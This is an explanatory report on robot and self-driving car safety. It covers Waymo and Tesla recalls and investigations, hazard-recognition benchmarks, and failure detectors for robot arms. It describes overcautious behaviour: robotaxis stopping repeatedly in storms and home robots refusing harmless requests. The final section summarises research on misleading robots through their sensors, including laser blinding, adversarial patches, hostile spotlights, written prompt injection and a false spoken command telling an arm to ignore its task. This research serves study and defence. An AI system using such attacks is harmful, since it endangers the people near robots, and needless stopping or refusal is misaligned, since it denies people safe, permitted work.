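A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) described the permanent remedy as still under development, and Waymo has apparently not filed one since. However, when the cars returned to San Antonio in September, CultureMap San Antonio reported software updates that improve how they detect floodwater and adjust their route, along with alerts that react faster to heavy rain. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

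### Recognising a hazard and giving it priority

Another Waymo recall more clearly separates failing to recognise a danger from failing to respond to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in six events in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed these entries to failing to recognise the construction zone, to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, or to both.

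A car with the priority fault drives into one danger while avoiding another. For example, it might swerve away from a slow lorry into a coned-off lane where people are working. Training the detector on more pictures of cones would help a car that doesn't recognise the closure, but not one whose planner gives avoiding the lorry priority over staying out of the closed lane.

Waymo's update addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The whole driverless fleet had it by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The update may still have reduced the rate of these incidents, which depends on how many closures the cars passed. Waymo again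 narrowed the operating conditions, this time by taking its cars off freeways.

The second recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Stopping was the right response, but the cars needed to stay stopped until the danger had passed. Waymo had already recalled cars in December 2025 for driving past stopped school buses.

### When stopping creates the danger

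On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Elsewhere in the city, a passenger wrote that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in 90 minutes and that he could no longer reach customer support. Several of the cars caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended its service for the day. It agreed to pause again on 23 November, before more heavy rain (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

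Stopping too early is much safer for the people inside than driving into a flood. But whether a stop is safe overall depends on where the car stops. A car standing in the shallowest lane can delay an ambulance or force other drivers into deeper water. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as the case of Knudsen's car in the church car park shows.

Robotaxis with the same software may also make this error at the same time all over a city, whereas one overcautious human driver blocks only one lane. Suppose 100 cars each pull over ten times in an hour and a half, and each stop takes three minutes of a remote worker's time. That would keep 33 workers busy. If each car stopped only once in ten hours, one worker would be enough. The passenger in San Francisco guessed that he couldn't get through because too many calls were coming in at once. A fleet can also stop because of a malfunction rather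 than caution. In April, a malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu standing in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web.

An overcautious home robot mostly errs by refusing requests. Suppose a robot gets 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, and refuses that one and 5% of the harmless ones. Its owner sees about ten needless refusals for each justified one, and will probably learn to override them all. Freezing halfway through a task can be worse than refusing it, for example if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's feet.

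### How researchers test hazard recognition

Engineers can write a rule that keeps a robot arm away from people, but they can't list every combination of objects that might hurt someone. Many therefore hope to use general-purpose models trained on large collections of text and images, which may have learned that water near a power strip is dangerous. One kind, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text and answers in text. It can plan a robot's task or check a plan, but unlike a VLA it doesn't output movements.

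The best-known tests of whether such models recognise everyday dangers are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) started with pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports. They then used AI to generate more text and images, producing 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also had a program write "robot constitutions", which are plain-language rules that steer the model's decisions.

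The highest alignment rate that Sermanet and colleagues report is 84.3%, so the model's answer differed from the benchmark's in about one case in six. How bad this is depends on whether the errors are false alarms or missed dangers. Suppose half of 100 situations are dangerous. A model that flags all 50 dangers and also 16 harmless situations scores 84%, and would make a robot annoying. A model that raises no false alarms but misses 16 of the dangers gets the same score, and would make a robot hazardous.

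The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, came out with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), DeepMind's report on its robot models. It has three parts:

| Part | What the model receives | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A written scenario, based on real injuries | Which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, and how severe after a given action |
| Constraints | A picture and the robot's physical limits | Which objects the robot may handle |
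| Video | A realistic AI-generated clip | For example, the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury |

One item in the constraints part describes a robot that can carry up to 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and cannot lift more than 20. The model has to point to the objects in the picture that meet these limits. The video part has only 287 examples in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software.

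Asking about the injury both before and after an action is useful because it separates knowing that a condition is dangerous from knowing that an action would create it. A model might know that a wet floor is slippery but not realise that the robot's mopping would make the floor slippery.

### What a question leaves out

A test question such as "which injury is most likely?" implies that a hazard is present. Nobody asks a working robot this question, so its software has to decide when to check for danger. The test images also already show the hazard, whereas a robot may have to turn its head or move a box to bring a hazard such as a power strip into view.

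A model must also detect the danger early enough for the robot to stop. Suppose a video shows that the last chance to prevent an injury comes 4 seconds in. If the model needs 1.5 seconds to produce an answer and the arm needs another half-second to stop, the model must have enough evidence by 2 seconds. A model that identifies the correct moment only after processing the whole clip would get full marks but stop the arm too late.

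In some ways the test is harder than the real situation. A full suitcase and an empty one look the same in a picture, but a robot with a force sensor can lift one slightly and feel the difference. A robot can also ask someone, or watch for another second. A low score on questions about single images may therefore underestimate what a well-equipped robot could do.

*IS-Bench* (2025) covers some of these gaps by having a VLM control a simulated robot through household tasks and scoring what happens along the way as well as the result. For example, a robot told to heat soup could complete the task but leave an empty pan on a lit stove, a danger that a check of the soup alone would miss.

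Even the leading models did not consistently recognise and reduce risks. The researchers think the main bottleneck is noticing the risk rather than choosing a response. The car in the San Antonio case had the opposite problem, because it detected the water and then responded badly, so improving the same step may not help every machine. Having the models reason about safety made them safer but lowered the share of tasks they completed. Some of this loss may be justified, if the only way to finish was unsafe, but it could also come from needless refusals or from extra steps that distract the model. A test of only dangerous tasks couldn't reveal this loss, because a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

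The simulator models only changes that the robot causes. It leaves out events such as a child running into the kitchen or someone reaching across the table, although a moving arm is most likely to hurt someone in such situations. And because *IS-Bench* evaluates planning, a good score doesn't guarantee that a physical arm would carry out the safe plan properly.

*EmbodiSafety*, a newer benchmark by Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), also tests decisions over time. It combines 1,092 tasks about a single moment with 540 that follow a longer sequence, across 844 visual scenarios. The researchers argue that testing whether a model follows rules or labels scenes as safe or unsafe does not adequately measure whether it understands hazards and makes safe decisions. They also prepared 40,000 training examples meant to make models safer.

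### Understanding in words and in movement

The argument for general-purpose models is that there are too many possible hazards for engineers to list. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the commonsense constraints of working around people as innumerable, and a model trained on millions of texts and pictures will have learned many that no engineer wrote down. The top alignment rate of 84.3% on ASIMOV is some evidence that models can apply this knowledge to decisions about robots.

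But a correct description of a hazard helps only if it changes what the robot does. In tests on LIBERO-Plus, VLAs often carried out their usual task even when the instruction named a different object, such as "butter" instead of "soup". Adding "keep the glass away from the power strip" may not change the arm's movement either. A plausible reason is that a model learns to describe hazards from text and images, but learns to move from demonstrations, in which people rarely carry water over a power strip or show how to avoid doing so.

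This evidence is indirect because the LIBERO-Plus tests measured whether robots followed instructions, not whether they avoided hazards. Newer models may also connect words and movement better. A more direct experiment would give a robot the same instruction in pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the usual movement is dangerous, such as with and without the power strip. Researchers could compare the model's spoken answer with the path of the arm. If the model named the danger but the arm moved the same way in both scenes, recognizing the danger would not have made the robot safer. The experiment would also need pairs with a harmless difference, such as a doormat in place of the power strip, to identify robots that stop for anything unusual.

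Until such results exist, letting a general-purpose model block an action is safer than relying on its knowledge to shape the movement. The model could refuse a task before the arm starts, or trigger a stop that doesn't depend on the VLA following an instruction. It would still have to detect the danger in time, and each false alarm would block or interrupt a safe task.

Google DeepMind's robots are meant to reason about safety before they act and to trigger separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese and says that "no single slice is a perfect barrier". But the layers cover different dangers. Collision avoidance can keep an arm from hitting a hand without identifying it as a hand, but it can't recognise that a glass of water shouldn't pass over a power strip. The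 general-purpose model may be the only layer that protects against hazards of that kind.

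## Can a robot tell when its own sensing has failed?

A car can slow down for fog only if its software detects that fog is hiding part of the road. Engineers call this degradation detection, which means that a system monitors whether its sensors still work well enough to rely on. The most detailed public record of such monitoring failing concerns Tesla's cars.

### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

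Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation and opened a more thorough engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), has the same title as the summary that opened the engineering analysis.

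By then the agency had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The driving software therefore failed to detect the obstacle for the same reason that the monitor failed to detect that the cameras were impaired. Whether or not Tesla should have kept its radar, a monitor that relies only on the cameras' images shares the cameras' weaknesses.

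Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. It started developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though the drivers would still have needed to react to the earlier alert. NHTSA is concerned that both the original system and the updated one fall short, and is looking at six more incidents.

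Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor works, because a driver who gets a timely warning and slows down doesn't appear in crash reports. The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

In April 2025, Tesla said that a new capability, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The phrase presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw brightness values instead of a picture processed for human eyes, in which very bright areas all look almost equally white. This could well help when the sun is low, but it can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum value, and it does little about light scattered by fog or dust.

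NHTSA asked for a technical description and test results in its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* suggests that the document shows radar detecting dangers that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, as the site admits that it doesn't know the contents.

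Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon-counting and the radar document. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA had announced neither by early December 2026.

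### Why a blinded camera is hard to notice

A lidar whose laser has failed returns no points, which software can easily recognise as a fault. A camera facing a low sun, however, still delivers 30 pictures a second, on time and at the right size. In fog, the picture may show only a grey road and a grey sky. The detector then outputs an empty list, as it would on a clear day with nobody around, so the list alone cannot show whether the road is empty or the fog is hiding something.

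The detector's confidence scores don't help much either. A simple classifier computes a weighted sum *z* of an image's features and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If *z* is 3, the score is 0.95. If glare then doubles every feature value, *z* rises to 6 and the score to 0.998, even though the classifier never trained on an image like this. The score depends on which side of the boundary between classes the image falls on and how far from it, and an image very different from the training images can fall far from the boundary.

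How degraded a view can be before it becomes unsafe also depends on the car's speed. If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a car at 50 kilometres per hour can still stop in time, but one at 100 cannot, because it needs about 69 metres. A useful monitor would therefore estimate how far ahead the cameras can still show a person or a car, and compare that with the car's stopping distance.

### Checking the signal

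The simplest monitors examine the images without interpreting the scene. Software can check that each picture arrives on time and differs from the last one, since a frozen camera may keep sending the same frame. It can then measure how many pixels are at maximum brightness, how much contrast the picture has and how sharp its edges are. Finally, it can check whether the picture shows something it should, such as lane markings that are normally visible 80 metres ahead.

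These checks need little computation, and an engineer can understand why one of them raised an alarm. But an average over the whole picture can miss a failure in a small, important area. In a camera with a 60-degree view and 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a car 100 metres ahead takes up about 33 by 27 pixels, or 0.04% of the picture. A patch of glare covering 1% of the picture is more than twenty times as large as the car, so it could hide the car and barely change the average. The monitor therefore has to check the area around the vehicle's own planned path separately.

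A monitor that checks for low contrast can also raise false alarms, because a white lorry filling the view or a snowy field has little contrast even when the camera is working. Engineers can train a classifier on labelled examples of fog, glare and dirty lenses to distinguish degraded views from such scenes. Tesla apparently did something like this, since NHTSA asks for the training data, thresholds and error counts of two components called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". If Tesla has counted how often each one missed a degraded view, those counts would be better evidence of how well the monitor works than the nine crashes are.

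A classifier like this covers only the problems that someone thought to label, so researchers have also looked for ways to detect input that is unusual for any reason.

### Measuring how unfamiliar the input is

An out-of-distribution score is a number that rises as the input becomes less like the training data. One way to compute it is to run the training images through the robot's visual encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and store those lists. When a new image arrives, the software measures the distance from its list to the nearest stored ones. A picture of a familiar table is close to the stored lists, while one taken through a smeared lens should be further away.

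Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several such scores in FAIL-Detect, a system that monitors robot arms trained by imitation. The score that worked best comes from a network trained to convert what the robot senses during successful runs into standard random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the resulting noise values. If there were ten values, familiar input would score about 10 on average and above 30 less than once in a thousand times. Input unlike anything in the successful runs tends to produce values of the wrong size, so a score of 60 would be a strong sign that something had changed.

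Another of their scores uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, so its outputs are meaningless but consistent. The second learns to reproduce those outputs on data from successful runs. It still matches the first network on similar data but usually doesn't on unfamiliar data, because it never learned what the first network outputs there.

These methods are attractive because they need no examples of failure. Xu and colleagues point out that even a simple task, placing a square on a peg, can fail in many ways. The square may slip out early or late, land tilted in one of several ways, or stay on the table. Collecting examples takes effort (one earlier project they cite gathered about 2,000 attempts) and is unacceptable if the failure is the robot hitting someone.

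But unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a problem. In one test, Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to clean up a spill with white and grey ones. The robot could still succeed, so an alarm about the green towel would sometimes have stopped it unnecessarily. Missing a real problem is more dangerous. If the training data include many pictures of foggy roads, a foggy road is familiar and gets a low score, even when the fog hides a stopped car.

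### Comparing several predictions

Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar images, but not on unfamiliar ones. If five networks put the chance that an object is a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the car should slow down because they disagree, which the average of 0.5 doesn't show.

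Such an ensemble has long been a standard way to estimate uncertainty, but Xu and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation because the robot has to run every network. Five copies of a large VLA would need roughly five times the computing power, or take five times as long to respond on the same hardware. The networks' predictions also won't differ over something that none of them can detect. If glare has erased the pedestrian from the image, all five networks will probably classify the road as empty.

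If a policy generates movements partly at random, the robot can use a version that needs less computation. It generates several possible movements from the same image and measures how much they vary. It can also check whether each new chunk of movements is consistent with the previous one. A large spread may mean that the policy is uncertain, but it may also mean that there are two good ways around an obstacle.

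### Failure detectors for VLAs

*SAFE* (2025) starts from the observation that when a VLA is failing, the numbers inside its network tend to look similar across tasks. In a plot of these numbers for ten simulated tasks, failing runs clustered in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone", and successful runs stayed outside it.

The detector works in four steps:

1. Each time the VLA processes an image, the software copies the numbers in its last layer, just before it turns them into a movement.
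2. A small network converts them into a value between 0 and 1.
3. The detector adds this value to a running total, which serves as the failure score.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold for that point in the task, the robot stops or a person takes over.

To train the small network, the researchers labelled each recorded run as either a success or a failure. Training raises the values throughout failed runs and lowers them throughout successful ones. Labelling whole runs saves a lot of work because nobody has to mark when a run went wrong, but the detector also learns from the early part of failed runs, when nothing may have gone wrong yet. It could therefore partly learn which tasks are hard. Testing it on tasks left out of training reduces this concern.

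The next table shows average ROC-AUC in simulation, in percent. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the failure score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The VLA's confidence in its own output | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Spread among ten sampled movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 79.7 | 71.0 |
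| Agreement between successive movements | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Distance from the internal numbers of earlier runs | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| *SAFE* | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The first row matters most for safety. It shows the best of four ways to use the VLA's own confidence, and even this was only slightly better than guessing. The researchers could compute this measure for only two of the models, but *SAFE* averaged 77 on new tasks with the same two. The network contained information about the coming failure, but this information hardly affected its confidence in its output.

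*SAFE*'s lead over the other methods is less certain than the averages suggest, because it comes mostly from OpenVLA and from one set of tasks in a second simulator. With π0-FAST on new tasks, a method that checks whether successive movements agree scored slightly higher than *SAFE* (85.3 against 80.4). The LIBERO tests also held out only three of ten tasks at a time, so a few unusual tasks could change the ranking.

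Xu and colleagues instead measure FAIL-Detect by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. Its best score in simulation was about 76%. At that accuracy, a detector that raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs would catch about 57% of failures. Over 1,000 runs of which 50 fail, it would catch about 29 failures, miss 21 and interrupt 48 runs that would have succeeded. An operator might accept this in a warehouse where a failure means a dropped parcel, but not if the 21 missed failures could injure someone.

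### How early the alarm comes

A detector can be accurate but too slow. FAIL-Detect typically raised its alarm before a successful run would have ended. This saves time because the robot can start again sooner, but the alarm may still come after the harmful movement. In one example from *SAFE*, the internal numbers entered the failure zone when the robot dropped a pot mid-task. If the pot had been full of boiling water, an alarm at that moment would have been too late to prevent the spill.

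*SAFE*'s running total adds its own delay. Suppose the small network outputs about 0.2 per step in a normal run and 0.9 once something has gone wrong, and the threshold is 2 points above the normal total. Each bad step narrows the gap by 0.7, so the alarm comes after three steps. If the robot moves for half a second per step, the delay is 1.5 seconds, during which a gripper moving at half a metre per second can travel 75 centimetres. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but let brief disturbances trigger false alarms.

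For both detectors, failure also means not completing the task, so they would learn to treat a completed run as normal even if the arm bumped someone on the way to the cup. To protect people, engineers would have to label such contact as failure too, or use a separate monitor to detect it.

### Setting the threshold

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go. Both *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past scores without assuming that they follow any particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

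Suppose an engineer records 99 successful runs that the detector hasn't trained on, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. For each run, the engineer writes down the highest score it reached, then sorts the 99 numbers from smallest to largest. The position of the threshold in this list is

*k* = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Say this is 0.62. From then on, the robot raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds 0.62.

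This works because, if the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. If the formula doesn't give a whole number, the engineer rounds up.

The number of runs limits how strict the target can be. With 99 runs, the lowest possible false-alarm target is 1%, which puts the threshold at the largest score. A target of one in a thousand would need 999 successful runs. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. For a particular set, the real rate is usually between 2% and 9%.

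*SAFE* and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold over the course of a task. Scores may normally rise when the gripper closes on an object, for example, and a single threshold high enough to allow for this would be too lenient during the rest of the task. The threshold at each moment is the average score at that moment plus a margin, wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with the chosen probability.

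The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. A detector that output random numbers would meet the 5% target but would catch only 5% of failures. The share of failures a detector catches depends on how good its score is, and engineers can measure that share only by testing the detector on failures.

The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. Suppose the engineer recorded the 99 runs in the morning, and afternoon sun raises every score by 0.1 without affecting the robot's work. Four of the original scores were above 0.62. If another 25 were between 0.52 and 0.62, runs like those would now cross the threshold too, and false alarms would rise from about 5% to almost 30%. Fog, which removes detail from an image, could instead lower the scores, and a failing run might then stay below the threshold. In both cases, the new run is no longer equally likely to take each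 place in the ranking, which was the only basis for the 5% figure.

This is a problem because the monitor should detect changed conditions. *SAFE* stretches the assumption in its own tests by setting the threshold on familiar tasks and applying it to new ones. An engineer can record new calibration runs after moving a robot to another room, but can't record 99 successful runs in every density of fog. Reliably detecting when the old threshold no longer applies would itself solve much of the problem.

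Conformal thresholds are still useful because they let a company choose a false-alarm rate for known conditions instead of guessing at a threshold. A sudden rise in alarms can also show that conditions have changed. But if 50 arms each make 60 picks an hour, a 5% rate produces 150 false alarms an hour. At two minutes each, these would keep five people busy. Lowering the rate to 1% would require only one person, but the robots would miss more failures.

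Makers of driver assistance systems face the same pressure. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring an alert that came too often, but a silent yellow message is easier to overlook.

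### Handing over to a person

If the monitor works and the car has several seconds left, driver assistance is usually designed to alert the driver, who is supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA writes that in the nine Tesla crashes, the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

The letter asks Tesla to divide the delay into stages: recognising the fog or glare after it first comes into view, deciding whether to stay engaged, and so on until the alert and the handover. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 28 metres each second. If recognition takes one second, the alert another half-second and the driver three seconds to look up, understand and brake, the car travels 125 metres before it starts to slow. Firm braking adds 55 metres, for a total of 180.

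After a sequence like this, no driver can avoid a stopped car that appears in the fog 60 metres ahead. The system has to alert the driver when visibility starts to fall, before an obstacle appears. It also helps if the car slows down while it waits for the driver. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would shorten the total distance from 180 metres to about 144, and the driver would take over at 75 kilometres per hour instead of 100.

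A driver who isn't watching the road probably needs more than three seconds to respond. NHTSA wants Tesla to explain 15 examples of its publicity, including a video of a man making espresso in a moving Tesla, with his seat back and the steering wheel out of reach. Tesla also wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to look up when it starts to snow. The agency also asks Tesla for its research on how long drivers take to respond and what they think the system can do in poor visibility.

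An attentive driver may do much better than the car in glare, by lowering the sun visor or moving their head. In dense fog, a person may see no further than the cameras, and handing over helps mainly because the person decides to slow down, which the car could decide to do itself.

### Asking a remote helper

A robotaxi or a warehouse robot can call a remote worker for help. This is most useful when the sensors work but the software can't interpret the scene. The worker may recognise at once that a strange shape in the aisle is a collapsed stack of boxes. If mud covers a lens, though, the worker can't see the scene either, and needs another camera or a person on the spot.

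The remote helper also needs time. Even if the helper answers within ten seconds and understands the scene in another five, a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel more than 200 metres in the meantime. The robot therefore has to make itself safe before it asks for help, normally by slowing down or stopping, and the helper can then get it moving again. In a storm, many cars may need help at the same moment, as Waymo's passengers in San Francisco found in November.

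### Slowing, stopping and restoring the view

For a robot arm, stopping is often a good response to failed sensing. The arm can also move back along the path it just took, which was clear a moment ago, although someone may have stepped into it since. Stopping is harder for a legged humanoid, which can fall if it cuts its power.

Stopping can be the worst choice on a fast road. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it is unclear whether failed sensing played a part. But the crashes show that a stationary car can be deadly when the drivers behind don't expect it, and in fog those drivers would have even less time to react.

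A car that has lost part of its view should usually slow until it can stop within the distance it can still see, switch on its hazard lights and leave the road at the next safe place. It needs some remaining vision to do this, so a warning at the first sign of fog is much more useful than one after the image has gone blank. If the loss is sudden, the car may have to rely for a few seconds on its last good images and its own measured movement. At 14 metres per second, it would travel 42 metres in three seconds on old information, and a pedestrian could step into the lane in that time.

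A robot can fix some problems itself. It can run the wipers, wash a lens, turn on the headlights or change the camera's exposure, and a robot with a movable head can look from another angle. If the picture improves, the robot can carry on. If it doesn't, the failed attempt is further evidence that the sensor is impaired, and gives the robot a stronger reason to stop than a single high score would.

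## Can someone mislead a robot through its sensors?

A person with a bright lamp could deliberately hide a stopped car from a robot's camera, as low sun can by accident. The attacker doesn't have to break into the robot's software or even touch the robot, because its sensors respond to whatever light, sound and radio waves reach them. Unlike an accident, an attack is planned, so the attacker can choose the time, the place and the method that works best.

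### Changing the scene, the signal or the message

The simplest way to mislead a robot is to change the scene. A printed pattern, an oddly shaped object or a coloured lamp alters the picture while the camera works normally. To design a pattern, researchers usually take a model they can inspect, compute how each pixel of the pattern affects its output, and adjust the pixels until the model makes large errors. The pattern may also mislead other models.

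*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by placing a patterned square, 25 centimetres wide, under an object on the table. The policy used to design the pattern succeeded in 95.5% of attempts without it and 32.5% with it. A random pattern lowered success to 62%, so about half of the loss came from putting something unfamiliar on the table. A second policy, LaWAM, which was not used in the design, succeeded in 99% of attempts with no pattern and 92% with the random one, but only 37% with the designed one.

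An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. A laser can flood a camera with light, and radio interference can corrupt the picture on its way to the computer. Some cameras use a motion sensor to steady the image. Ultrasound can shake that sensor, so the camera corrects for movement that isn't happening and blurs the picture. A lidar may register a pulse from someone else's laser as an echo of its own and output a point where there is nothing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that this is hard to recognise because the false signal arrives through the same physical channel as the real one, and the attacker never touches the sensor or its data.

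The third way to mislead a robot is to show its camera written instructions, which works only if the robot can read. A vision-language model processes the owner's instruction and the camera images in one network, so it may treat words on a sign as another instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ordinary pedestrian detectors don't have this weakness because they can't follow written instructions. It came with the general-purpose models that many engineers hope will recognise everyday hazards.

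### Interfering with a robot arm's sensors

In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. They recorded what each attack did to real sensors or took its effects from earlier work, then reproduced those effects in LIBERO at three strengths and ran four VLAs. Finally, they attacked a real Franka arm that moved blocks. It had one camera facing the table, another on its wrist, and a microphone for spoken instructions. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded on the real arm.

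| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Blinding the camera with a laser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projecting a false image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cut and misjoined images from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blurring the image with ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
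| Drowning out the spoken instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Adding a false spoken instruction | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A fall from ten successes to zero is far too large to be chance. But ten attempts is a small number, and a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time would still occasionally fail all ten.

The attacks worked both in simulation and on the real arm, but the simulation badly underestimated some of them. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned, yet π0 still succeeded in 91% of attempts under the strongest simulated projection, compared with one in ten on the real arm. This may be partly because the policies had only an hour of demonstrations from the real arm. Whatever the cause, a good score under simulated interference is weak evidence that a robot would withstand real interference.

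The false spoken instruction told the robot to ignore its task and not move. OpenVLA-OFT never completed the task after hearing it, while π0 and π0-fast mostly carried on. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA-OFT's better language following, which also made it easier to hijack. Standing still is usually about the safest way for a robot to fail, but the camera attacks had worse effects. Grippers opened and dropped objects, arms hit objects or their surroundings, and some arms moved erratically.

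### A spotlight, and a cure that cost the robot its colour vision

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes an attack that uses only a lamp. A program called FLARE varies the colour, brightness, height and beam width of a simulated spotlight. Over 300 trials, it searches for the setting that makes the task fail and pushes the arm furthest from its normal path. FLARE works without access to the policy's internal numbers, and the lamp's settings don't change once it is in place.

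They tested SmolVLA, a small open model, with ordinary training and then with a common remedy, randomly changing the colours, brightness and sharpness of the training images. The table gives success rates in percent, from 500 attempts per condition under the spotlights. In the last column, the policy received images without colour.

| Tasks | Training | Normal light | Random spotlight | FLARE's spotlight | Greyscale |
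|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Random colours | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Object | Random colours | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| Long | Ordinary | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | Random colours | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

Random spotlights caused most of the ordinary policy's loss in performance. FLARE's search had more effect on how far the arm strayed, which is closer to a measure of danger. In the long tasks, the largest deviation was 62 centimetres under random spotlights and 116 centimetres under FLARE's, enough that the arm could reach a person standing well clear of its usual path.

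The last column shows that the remedy did not fully succeed. The policy did equally well without colour because it had stopped using colour. During training, the same red object might appear green in one picture and blue in another while the correct movement stayed the same, so the easiest thing for the network to learn was to ignore colour. The normal score hardly changed because most LIBERO tasks don't require telling identical shapes apart by colour.

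Watanabe and colleagues tested for this loss on a real robot arm by asking it to pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, 80 times in normal light. The ordinary policy succeeded 63 times and took the wrong colour only twice. The policy trained on random colours succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, which is no better than chance. A robot with this fault could pass every lighting test and still fetch the bottle with the red warning cap instead of the one with the blue cap.

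ChromaGuard, the paper's own remedy, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but leaves hue alone. With it, the arm succeeded 76 times in normal light and 71 under the hostile spotlight, and it never took the wrong ball in normal light. The larger model π0.5 picked the right and wrong balls about equally often even after ordinary training, and ChromaGuard didn't change that. The evidence that the usual remedy destroys colour vision on a real arm therefore comes from one model, though the mechanism is simple enough that it probably affects other models too.

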